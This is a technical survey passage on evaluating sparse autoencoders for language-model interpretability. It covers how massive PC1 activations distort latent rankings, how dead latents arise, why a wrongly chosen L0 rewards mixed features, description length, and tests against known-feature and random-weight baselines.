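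This problem affects only the top of the ranking. Across all latents, importance and recurrence were weakly positively correlated, and the sharing rate was already back at 46% for GPT-2's top 150. But researchers usually choose latents to study from the top.

The latents responsible point partly along PC1. Delisle and Tan call them tiles because together they cover PC1. Each model had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of its live latents, and at most 2.6% of the tiles were shared. Some dictionaries also had a latent that pointed almost exactly along PC1, and that latent recurred in every run.

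### Why TopK has no unique way to represent PC1

Consider an activation that extends a distance a along the PC1 direction v and has no other component. A single latent pointing along v can reconstruct it with a value of a. So can two latents that lean away from v by the same angle θ on opposite sides:

$$d_\pm = \cos\theta\; v \pm \sin\theta\; u, \qquad a v = \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(d_+ + d_-)$$

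Here u can be any unit vector perpendicular to v. The parts of the two latents perpendicular to v cancel, so the error is zero for every choice of u and every angle below 90 degrees. TopK limits how many latents are active, not how large their values are, so with 64 latents available it does not favor any one of these infinitely many solutions.

With a = 10 and θ = 60°, both latents have a value of 10. Another training run might use the same angle but a u perpendicular to this run's. The cosine similarity between the two runs' latents would be cos²θ = 0.25, below the threshold of 0.7.

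The cancellation also makes each latent look important. Setting one of the pair to zero causes a squared error of 100, as much as removing both. Of that error, 75 lies in a direction where the original activation had no component. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent's contribution that lay outside PC1. This caused 97.5% as much damage as removing the whole latent, while removing only the part along PC1 caused about 1%. The importance score therefore mostly measured the broken cancellation inside the SAE. The effect was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, where the part outside PC1 accounted for 71%.

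An L1 penalty does distinguish between the solutions. In the example, the latent values add up to 20 for the pair but to 10 for the single aligned latent, which would therefore have the lower penalty. The sharing rates of the 50 most important latents differ accordingly between types of SAE:

| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6% | 33% | 32% | 47% | 97% |
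| GPT-2 | 6% | 18% | 12% | 11% | 100% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10% | 14% | 12% | 86% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 62% | 61% | 99% | 97% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 81% | 73% | 76% | 79% | 97% |

The JumpReLU SAEs in this comparison reset their thresholds on a schedule instead of learning them. Gated SAEs gave erratic results, perhaps because their penalty acts on the gate that selects latents rather than directly on the latents' values. On Pythia-6.9B, raising that penalty from 7 to 8 increased the sharing rate from 15% to 77%.

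Delisle and Tan also added an L1 penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2. At the strongest setting, the sharing rate of the top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and the content FVU changed by less than 1%. Unlike in the example, the number of latents partly aligned with PC1 rose, from 65 to 1,307, and no single aligned latent replaced them. These latents did become consistent between runs, with 72% of them shared.

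The right penalty strength also has to be found by trial. In a separate GPT-2 experiment that limited gradient size, the same penalty left only 53 latents alive, and the SAE explained none of the content variance.

### Taking PC1 out before training

The remedy that Delisle and Tan propose, which they call bypass, does not change the SAE's sparsity rule. They subtract the mean and the PC1 component from each activation, train the SAE on what remains, and add both back to its output:

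$$\hat{x} = \bar{x} + v_1 v_1^\top (x - \bar{x}) + \mathrm{SAE}\!\left((I - v_1 v_1^\top)(x - \bar{x})\right)$$

The language model still receives the large values that its attention heads need. For an existing SAE, researchers can instead leave latents that are noticeably aligned with PC1 out of the importance ranking, which removes at most 4% of the live latents. Both methods restored the sharing rate of the top 50:

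| Model | All latents | Top 50 | Top 50, aligned latents left out | Top 50, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 47% | 6% | 78% | 73% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 63% | 6% | 90% | 92% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 48% | 6% | 95% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 40% | 91% | 95% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 58% | 87% | 96% | 94% |

Bypass also improved reconstruction. On Qwen-2.5-7B, it cut the content FVU by 34% and the delta loss by 44%, from 0.115 to 0.065. On the other models, the content FVU fell by 1–5% and the delta loss by 1–11%. A standard SAE uses about 63 of its 64 active latents on PC1 for each massive token, and bypass frees them for other content. The comparison slightly favors bypass, which stores one additional number per token. With 63 active latents instead of 64, bypass kept 99% of its gain in content FVU on Qwen and 68–80% on three other models.

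The rest of the dictionary hardly benefited. The sharing rate over all latents stayed between 44% and 68%, and the average accuracy of classifiers that used 20 latents changed by less than one percentage point. After bypass, automatically written descriptions predicted the activity of the top latents clearly better in five of eight models, but less accurately in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 2B. Bypass also leaves one number per token that the SAE does not explain.

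### Dropping the first token

A simpler fix is to leave out the first token of each text, where massive activations are most common. This lowered PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. The share fell only from 96% to 92% in Pythia-1.4B and stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, because later tokens in these models also have massive activations. The Llama result also depends on the special start token that its tokenizer adds. Without that token, leaving out the first token lowered the share only to 91%.

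SAEs trained without very long activations can reconstruct those activations poorly. GPT-2 SAEs trained this way did slightly better on ordinary tokens, but their FVU on all tokens was 3.5, far worse than the 1 they would get by always guessing the mean. Qwen Scope, a suite of SAEs for the Qwen models, also filtered out very long activations in training. One of its layer 7 SAEs has an FVU of 1.02 on all tokens but 0.24 when the longest 0.8% of activations are excluded. A score for such an SAE means little unless the filter used in the evaluation is also reported.

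The gap between content FVU and total FVU varies among other released SAEs. Content FVU is typically about twice total FVU in Gemma Scope 2, but only 2–5% higher in the original Gemma Scope, in Llama Scope (a similar suite for Llama-3.1-8B) and in OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2. The gap is small for OpenAI's SAEs because they were trained on activations of equal length. When Delisle and Tan scored one of them on the original activations instead, its content FVU was 11 times its total FVU.

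The recurrence problem does not occur where PC1 is less dominant. In both Gemma 2 models, the most important latents recurred more often than the rest, although the total FVU still understated the content FVU by a factor of three to five. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 holds only 11% of the variance, the top 50 latents had a sharing rate of 96% without any correction, compared with 8% in the middle layer.

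Most of these tests used small SAEs and Wikipedia text in chunks of up to 128 tokens. First tokens make up a larger share of short chunks than of long ones, so the distortion may be milder on longer texts, as it was for the Pythia-160M SAE.

### Constant outliers and dead latents

Massive activations occur at particular tokens, whereas *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) studies coordinates that are large at every token and hardly vary. This constant offset adds nothing to the variance, so it does not affect the denominator of the FVU, but it can leave most of a dictionary's latents dead. With identical settings, almost no latents died on GPT-2, while 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures.

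The damage is done before training starts. A latent with encoder direction w responds to an activation x with mean μ according to

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The first term is the same for every token. If it is strongly negative, no token can make the sum positive, so the latent never activates and its encoder weights get no gradient. Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the offset as γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ contains the standard deviation of each coordinate. For 100,000 tokens of roughly Gaussian activations, they derive the share of latents that start out dead in this way:

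$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The formula gives about 2% at γ = 2 and 39% at γ = 15, and approaches one half as γ grows. In a TopK SAE, many of the remaining latents also die, because the few that align best with the mean fill the top k places on every token. Across 454 layers of language, vision, protein and genomic models, γ had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the share of latents that died at the start for this reason.

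Training can correct this only if the SAE's bias learns the offset, which takes a very long time when γ is high. On synthetic data with γ of 30 or more, 75–90% of latents were still dead after two million steps. Subtracting the mean from the activations before training avoids the problem. In ESM3, a protein model, this cut the share of latents dead at the start of training from 83% to nearly zero. An SAE with 2,048 latents trained on the centred activations captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, compared with 73 for an uncentred SAE with 8,192 latents. Comparing SAEs of equal width is therefore misleading if one has many more dead latents.

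Delisle and Tan subtract the mean before training, so a constant offset does not explain their results. But variance concentrated in a few directions can also cause dead latents. In Evo1, a genomic model, four of 4,096 principal components account for 99% of the variance. After Simon and colleagues subtracted the mean, 73% of latents were still dead at the start of training, because only those aligned with the few dominant directions could rank among the top k. Whitening the activations reduced this to zero.

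## When the number of active latents is set wrongly

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that an SAE has a correct L0, and that training it at a different one gives it the wrong directions. Researchers who plot a sparsity–fidelity curve, by contrast, treat all fairly low values of L0 as equally legitimate.

### Fifty known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations from 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions. The base probability of being active fell steadily from 0.345 for the first feature to 0.05 for the last. Active features had strengths close to 1, and random correlations made some pairs likely to occur together and others unlikely to. On average 11 features were active at once, which is the data's true L0. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents, one per feature, at L0 values of 5, 11 and 18.

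With 11 active latents, the SAE learned every feature exactly. With 18, many latents still matched a feature, but others were mixtures of features. With 5, every latent was a mixture, and the latents for the most common features were the worst affected.

A smaller test shows where the mixtures come from. It used five features, each active 40% of the time, for a true L0 of 2. One of them, f₀, had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso initialized an SAE with the correct dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of f₀ but no component of one another. When the correlation with f₀ was −0.4, they gained a negative component of f₀, and when it was zero, they gained none. Similarly, a language model SAE's latent for French poetry might gain a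 negative component of the Harry Potter feature, because the two rarely occur together.

The forum post *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* explains that when L0 is too high, an SAE has more active latents than it needs and can reconstruct the data perfectly in several ways, so the squared error no longer identifies the correct dictionary. This damage is easier to undo than the damage from an L0 that is too low. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered L0 from 20 to 11 during training, the SAE still found the right features, but when they raised it from 2 to 11, many latents stayed wrong.

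### Why squared error rewards mixing

Suppose two features, f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0, 1), always have a strength of 1 when active. An SAE has two latents but can use only one per activation. It measures how far the activation extends along each latent's direction and multiplies the larger result by the corresponding direction.

The correct dictionary contains f₁ and f₂. When both features are active, the activation is (1, 1), and the SAE can reconstruct only one of them, for a squared error of 1. If the first latent is tilted to (0.8, 0.6) and the second is unchanged, the activation has a projection of 1.4 onto the tilted latent, so the reconstruction is (1.12, 0.84) and the error falls to 0.04. But when f₁ is active alone, the tilt raises the error from 0 to 0.36, because the reconstruction is (0.64, 0.48) instead of (1, 0).

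| Active features | Probability | Error, correct dictionary | Error, mixed dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ only | 0.2 | 0 | 0.36 |
| f₂ only | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.4 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Neither | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.4 | 0.088 |

Both SAEs have an L0 of 0.7, but the correct one explains 18% of the variance and the mixed one explains 82%. If the SAE can use two latents at once, the correct dictionary reconstructs everything perfectly, while the mixed one has an average error of about 0.4. Mixing therefore stops improving reconstruction once the SAE has enough active latents.

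Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum when some activations contain more features than the SAE may use. Suppose a latent tilts by a small amount ε towards a feature that is sometimes active but left out of the reconstruction. On those activations, the error falls by roughly 2ε times the product of the two features' strengths. On other activations, it rises only in proportion to ε². In the example, an ε of 0.1 cuts the error on (1, 1) from 1 to 0.80 and adds 0.01 when f₁ is alone. Gradient descent therefore moves away from the correct dictionary even if training starts there.

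The proof covers SAEs without biases, in which any two features that sometimes compete for a place among the active latents will mix. It does not explain the results of the five-feature test, where uncorrelated features stayed separate and anti-correlated ones mixed negatively. The likely reason is the decoder bias, which can supply the average amount of a missing feature. A latent can then improve the reconstruction of that feature only by encoding how far the feature departs from its average when the latent is active.

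The same thing happens when an SAE has too few latents in total. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) gave an SAE a single latent for two features, where the second was active only when the first was. The latent's cosine similarity with the second feature was about a quarter of its similarity with the first. They call this hedging. It comes from the squared error and gets worse in narrow SAEs, unlike feature absorption, which comes from the pressure towards sparsity and gets worse in wide ones.

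One test for hedging in language-model SAEs is to add 64 latents to a trained SAE, train it further and measure how far the old decoder directions shift along the new ones, beyond what random directions would produce. On Gemma 2 2B, the shift was much smaller in wide SAEs, though still above zero at 65,536 latents. L0 made little difference by comparison. But the test detects mixing with features that had no latent of their own, so it may miss the mixing that a low L0 causes between features that already had latents.

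### A better score for a worse dictionary

In the 50-feature data, the SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had an MSE of 2.73. An SAE that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built by hand from the true features, also limited to an L0 of 5, had an MSE of 4.88. That is about the error expected from leaving out an average of six of the 11 active features, since BatchTopK drops the weaker ones, whose strengths are a little below 1.

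At every L0 below 11, the correct dictionary reconstructs worse than the trained SAEs. Even at an L0 of 1, where the trained latents barely resemble the true features, the trained SAE reconstructs better. A new training method that found exactly the right features would therefore reconstruct worse than existing methods at every L0 below the true one, and its inventor might well discard it. A sparsity–fidelity curve could still compare methods fairly at higher L0, but on a real model nobody knows how high L0 must be.

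Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, reach a similar conclusion from information theory. For perpendicular features of strength 1, they show that an SAE whose latents each represent a single feature obeys

$$\mathrm{MSE} + L_0 = \text{true } L_0$$

under some simplifying assumptions about its weights. Every latent it does without costs one unit of error. An SAE that merges features can do better whenever those features occur together often enough, so the best-scoring dictionary depends on co-occurrence in the training data as well as on the type of SAE.

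### Looking for the right L0 in a language model

Without known features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the dictionary itself. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their directions overlap more. The score is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of the N decoder directions d:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

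Two latents for perpendicular features have a cosine similarity of 0. If each latent also has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the same third feature, the cosine similarity between the two latents rises to 0.09. On the 50-feature data, the score was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents at many L0 values on Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-1B. At layer 7 of the Llama model, the score had a clear minimum. At layer 5 of the Gemma model, it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 and rose sharply only at low L0. In both models, the sharp rise began below an L0 of about 200. Classifiers restricted to a few latents also did best around that L0 on a benchmark of over 100 tasks. At layer 12 of Gemma, the score was lowest at an L0 near 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and roughly 250 to 300 for JumpReLU SAEs.

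Most of the open-source SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100, which they consider too low. The L0 range of 20 to 200 that Karvonen and colleagues recommend for comparing SAEs also lies almost entirely below these estimates. If they are right, most comparisons have used L0 values at which mixing features lowers squared error. Steering would also work less well, because amplifying a mixed latent adds combinations of features that never occur in ordinary text.

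The agreement with the classifiers is the best evidence that the score is meaningful on real models, but it has another possible explanation. An SAE with a low L0 also leaves out weaker features, which would hurt classifiers even if its directions were correct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using the score to rule out L0 values that are clearly wrong, especially low ones, rather than to find an exact optimum. Using the score also requires training a series of SAEs. A procedure that adjusted L0 automatically during training worked well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

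### Whether there is one correct L0

The forum post *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* makes the strongest version of the claim, that the only valid L0 is the true one. But in its own experiments, the best L0 for SAEs with 25 latents trained on the 50-feature data was about 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. The correct L0 therefore depends on the SAE's width as well as on the model and the text.

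This matters if a language model has a very long tail of ever rarer features, a possibility a reader raised in response to the earlier post. The reply was that width and L0 are separate settings, and that even with infinitely many features, only a few should be active on any one input. The true L0 would then be finite, but no dictionary would be wide enough to reach it, and the correct L0 would rise somewhat as SAEs got wider.

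A single L0 may not suit all latents either. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how strongly ordinary activations project onto each decoder direction of the Gemma SAEs, reasoning that mixed latents project more strongly onto arbitrary inputs. At an L0 of 750, most projections were closer to zero than at 200, but some formed a separate group with very large values. They suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and still too low for others. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a threshold for each latent, also degraded much less at high L0 than BatchTopK SAEs, which apply one threshold to all latents.

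They assume throughout that features are single directions, and they tested only a few layers of two small models. The synthetic experiments establish that a low L0 can corrupt a dictionary, but the figure of about 200 for Gemma is much less certain.

### What the average leaves out

L0 is the sum of how often each latent is active. If latent i is active on a share $p_i$ of tokens, then

$$L_0 = \sum_i p_i$$

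A latent that is active on every token adds 1 to the sum of activation frequencies. A group of 1,000 latents that are each active on one token in 1,000 also adds 1 in total, so researchers need to look at the individual frequencies to tell these cases apart.

Dense latents are common. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) defines them as latents active on more than 10% of tokens. Near the end of Gemma 2 2B, the paper reports latents that raise or lower the scores of tokens with a particular first letter. Seven of these, for R, M, T, D, I, U and C, are each active on 11% to 16% of tokens and together add 0.99 to L0. Other dense latents track the position in a sentence or the model's uncertainty about the next token.

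The dense latents that Gao and colleagues found at an L0 of 512 resulted from too little sparsity, but Sun and colleagues show that dense latents can also reflect structure in the model's activations. They removed the directions spanned by an SAE's dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE, which learned almost no dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of other latents did not have this effect. Dense latents also tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, so an SAE uses two latents to represent the positive and negative sides of a single line.

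Dead latents add nothing to L0, so L0 does not show how many there are. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), nearly 14% of a TopK SAE's latents were dead, compared with about 1% under the paper's own training method. Reporting the share of dead latents alongside L0 takes almost no extra work.

The average L0 also hides differences between tokens. An SAE that uses 10 latents on half the tokens and 90 on the rest has an L0 of 50, like one that always uses 50. Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, call a fixed number of latents per token inefficient because some tokens carry more information than others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's proof requires only that some activations contain more than k features, so a TopK SAE with k set exactly to the true average would still be under pressure to mix features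 on every token above the average. BatchTopK can give such tokens more latents, but Oozeer and colleagues warn that rare latents with large values may then crowd out weaker, more informative ones.

L0 counts every nonzero activation equally, however small. Deng and colleagues' scale-invariant scores avoid this, but like L0 they don't account for the total number of latents in the SAE.

### Description length

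Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose a measure that takes account of width and precision as well as sparsity. They imagine sending someone the codes for a set of activations, along with the decoder that turns the codes back into activations, and count the bits this takes. The sender transmits the decoder only once, so with a large dataset nearly all the bits go on the codes. For each active latent, the message has to identify it among the D latents in the dictionary, which takes log₂ D bits, and give its value to a precision of B bits. The description length per token is therefore at most about

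$$\mathrm{DL} \approx L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

The comparison is only fair between SAEs that reconstruct equally well. For three such SAEs, the formula might give:

| SAE | L0 | Latents | Bits per value | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 16,384 | 7 | 50 × (7 + 14) = 1,050 |
| B | 45 | 1,048,576 | 7 | 45 × (7 + 20) = 1,215 |
| C | 50 | 16,384 | 12 | 50 × (12 + 14) = 1,300 |

SAE A has the shortest description, even though SAE B has the lowest L0. To find how many bits each latent value needs in practice, Ayonrinde and colleagues round the values more and more coarsely until the error exceeds a set tolerance. A value of 0.001 that makes no difference to the reconstruction would round to zero.

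For an open-source GPT-2 SAE with an L0 of 65 and 25,000 latents, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token at 7 bits per value. Sending the activation's 768 coordinates at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens has an L0 of 1 and takes about 2,006 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this dictionary because they multiplied the two terms in the bracket, which the formula adds. The SAE's description is 30% shorter than the dictionary's, though some of the saving may come from the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, which explains 93% of the variance.

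A more exact version uses the entropy of each latent's values, which also distinguishes cases with the same L0. For example, a latent active on half of all tokens adds 0.5 to L0, as does a group of 500 latents that are each active on one token in 1,000. Recording which latents are active takes 1 bit per token for the single latent but 5.7 bits per token for the group.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs with equal squared error. Wide SAEs with a low L0 learned latents that resembled whole digits, while narrow ones with a high L0 learned small fragments. The SAE that gave the shortest description was between these extremes, and its latents looked like pen strokes. Nobody knows the true features of these images, so the result's support for the idea depends on the judgement that strokes are the natural parts of a digit.

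Description length also discourages needless merging, but not when features are strongly correlated. Suppose features A and B are each active on 10% of tokens. An SAE can have one latent for each, or three latents for "A only", "B only" and "both". The dictionary with three latents always has the lower L0. If A and B are independent, indicating which latents are active takes 0.954 bits per token with three latents and 0.938 with two, so the correct dictionary has the shorter description. If A and B occur together on 8% of tokens, it takes 0.685 bits with three latents and still 0.938 with two, so the merged dictionary has the shorter description even though it is not the correct one.

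Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that the method cannot choose an L0 for a given width, because SAEs with the same width but different L0 values do not reconstruct equally well. Ayonrinde and colleagues vary width and L0 together, which requires training many SAEs to find a few with the same reconstruction error.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, used description length to question whether single directions are the right unit. They trained autoencoders that switch whole blocks of directions on or off, and these described the activations of the vision model DINOv3 more compactly than SAEs did. The recovered concepts typically had two to four dimensions. An ordinary SAE may need several active latents for each such concept, so an L0 of 60 could correspond to only 20 concepts.

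## Known features and random baselines: two sanity checks

When L0 is too low, an SAE can reconstruct activations better than the correct dictionary does. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used artificial data with 3,200 known features to test whether reconstruction is a better guide when L0 and width are both correct. They also trained SAEs on activations from real language models, with some of the SAEs' weights fixed at random values, to see how much worse the usual scores would get.

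### Measuring recovery

Their score for comparing a dictionary with known features comes from Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge. For each true feature $f_i$, the recovery score is the cosine similarity of the nearest decoder direction:

$$R(f_i) = \max_j\, \cos(f_i, d_j)$$

The mean max cosine similarity is the average, over all known features, of each feature's cosine similarity with its nearest latent. Surplus latents do not lower it, so it works for dictionaries of any width. However, one latent can be the nearest match for several features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) prevents this by matching latents to features one-to-one. An untrained dictionary also has a mean max cosine similarity above zero. In 100 dimensions, the nearest of 3,200 random directions has a cosine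 similarity of about 0.35 with any given feature.

The Conjecture researchers drew twice as many random features as there were dimensions. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. A ReLU SAE with one latent per feature recovered nearly all of them when its L1 penalty coefficient was between about 0.03 and 0.3. Dictionaries up to eight times wider than necessary did almost as well. This surprised the researchers, who had thought an SAE might reconstruct the data well without finding the features. They saw that failure only when the penalty was too low.

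### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues thought a test with two features per dimension was too easy, because SAEs for language models often have 32 or more latents per dimension. They therefore drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions. Features were active independently, 20 at a time on average, with strengths close to 1. All features were equally common in one version of the data, while in the other their frequencies had a long tail, from one activation in 16 to one in about 316,000. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, which matched the data.

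| SAE | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, long-tailed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 features) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

The BatchTopK figure for equal frequencies counts features with a recovery score above 0.8. On the equal-frequency data, the three unsuccessful SAEs still explained about 67% of the variance. On the long-tailed data, all four explained about 71%, even though TopK had found roughly five times as many features as the others.

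Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because strictly limiting the number of active latents per activation leaves less room for alternative solutions. Its success is still surprising, because about 44% of the activations contained more than 20 features, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's argument implies that TopK latents should mix features in that case. But with thousands of independent features, any two rarely compete for a place among the active latents, so the mixing may have been spread across too many features to bring the similarity below 0.8.

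The long-tailed result is less bad than it looks, because counting recovered features gives a feature that appears once in 316,000 activations the same weight as one that appears once in 16. The SAEs recovered almost only common features, but the most common 7% of features account for half of all feature activity in this data, and the most common 9% for 59%. The SAEs had therefore found directions for more than half of what was active. Differences in frequency can't explain their failures on the data where all features are equally common.

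Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four SAEs on SynthSAEBench, whose features are correlated. At an L0 of 20, TopK had a mean recovery score of 0.64, compared with 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. The ranking by variance explained was the same, at 90%, 84%, 80% and 77%. On this benchmark, the SAE with the best reconstruction also had the best recovery, although good reconstruction did not guarantee good recovery.

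### Why a good fit does not identify the dictionary

Mathematicians studied when a sparse dictionary is unique long before SAEs existed. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, apply their results to SAEs. Even with a known dictionary D, two different codes may give the same reconstruction. The restricted isometry property rules this out by requiring that sparse codes keep roughly their length when decoded:

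$$(1-\delta)\,\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\,\|z\|^2$$

Suppose this holds, with δ below 1, for all vectors with up to 2k non-zero entries. If two codes z and z′, each with k active latents, have the same reconstruction, then D(z − z′) = 0. Since z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries, the left-hand inequality implies that it is zero, so the codes are the same.

If each code only reconstructs the activation to within a distance ε, the same argument gives

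$$\|z - z'\| \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1-\delta}}$$

This limit is useful only if the error is small. When an SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, ε is typically about 0.55 times the length of a centred activation, so the limit allows the two codes to differ by more than that length. The roughly 70% of variance explained in the synthetic test is therefore far too low for the theory to give a useful guarantee.

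That test also packed 3,200 random feature directions into only 100 dimensions. A simpler condition guarantees a unique exact code if the number of active features is below (1 + 1/μ)/2, where μ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions. Here μ is about 0.5, so the guarantee covers only one active feature, while the test had 20. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as TopK's near-perfect recovery shows.

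An SAE also has to learn the dictionary, which requires enough data and enough variety in which features occur together. Suppose the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) are always active together, with varying strengths. The dictionary (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) reconstructs every such activation perfectly with two latents, just as the true dictionary does. Only activations that contain a single feature distinguish the two dictionaries, because the true one can reconstruct them with one latent and the other needs two. Nelson and colleagues therefore require, among other things, that no two latents always occur together.

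Even if a unique solution exists, an SAE may be unable to compute it. Its encoder is a single matrix followed by a simple nonlinearity, whereas classical sparse coding searches for the best code. Suppose an encoder projected each activation in the synthetic test onto every true feature. Because the features overlap, more than 50 of the roughly 3,180 inactive ones would typically have projections above 1, the usual strength of an active feature. A TopK encoder that relied on these projections would often pick the wrong features.

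Training can also get stuck. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) gives an example with two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), that occur separately. One latent responds equally to both and the other is dead, so every reconstruction is (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.5. No change to the decoder alone, and no small change to the encoder alone, can reduce the error.

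Tang and colleagues also show that an SAE can have almost no reconstruction error without recovering any true features. Their proof applies when there are more latents than features and features rarely occur together. Neither condition held in the 3,200-feature test, so the proof does not directly explain that result.

### Random weights in language-model SAEs

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three kinds of restricted SAE:

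- a frozen decoder, whose directions stay at their random starting values while the encoder trains
- a frozen encoder, whose directions stay random while the thresholds and the decoder train
- a loosely held decoder, whose directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values

They trained them on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, with 32 times as many latents as dimensions. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma at an L0 of 160, averaged over three training runs:

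| SAE | Variance explained | Classifier accuracy, one latent | Classifier accuracy, five latents | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Loosely held decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The editing score measures whether changing latents alters one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, while leaving other facts unchanged. In the fourth test, a language model predicted from an automatically written description whether a text would activate a latent. Its accuracy was 0.90 for fully trained latents and 0.88 with the loosely held decoder. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

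According to the paper's abstract, the baselines match fully trained SAEs on descriptions (0.87 versus 0.90), classifiers (0.69 versus 0.72) and editing (0.73 versus 0.72). But the classifier score comes from a baseline with a frozen decoder, while the description and editing scores come from one with a loosely constrained decoder. No strictly frozen SAE came close to the fully trained SAEs on every measure.

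The realistic minimum for these scores is about 0.5. Guessing gives the classifiers an accuracy of 0.5, and an edit that changed nothing would also score about 0.5, because it would leave all the other facts alone but never alter the intended one. This matches the editing score of 0.485 for a Llama SAE that failed in training and explained none of the variance. On Gemma's layer 12, a fully trained SAE scores 0.22 above 0.5, compared with 0.14 for one with a frozen encoder and 0.05 for one with a frozen decoder.

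At the other two sites, fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing. The baselines came close, at 0.48 to 0.52, mostly because full training hardly helped either. Classifier accuracy separated the fully trained SAEs from the baselines better at these sites. On Gemma's layer 19, a classifier using one latent reached an accuracy of 0.81 with full training and at most 0.73 with strictly frozen weights.

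Across all sites and baselines, fully trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons for variance explained, 21 of 30 for single-latent classifiers and 20 of 30 for editing. Each SAE had three runs, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

The results also depend on which weights are random. Classifiers and descriptions depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. An SAE with a frozen decoder can therefore do well on both because its encoder has learned something, even if its decoder directions are meaningless. Freezing the encoder is the stricter test of these two scores, and the SAE with a frozen encoder did worse on both. The frozen decoder in the table also contained some information about the model, because its directions came from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the real activations.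 With decoder directions drawn uniformly, the SAE explained only 43% of the variance.

### A direction held at 0.8 is not random

A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. Suppose a latent starts in direction s, and a feature g is perpendicular to s. The latent can move to

$$d = 0.8\,s + 0.6\,g$$

which satisfies the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The latent that starts nearest to a given feature can do slightly better still. Among 73,728 random starting directions, the nearest one has a similarity of about 0.09 with the feature, so it can reach 0.67.

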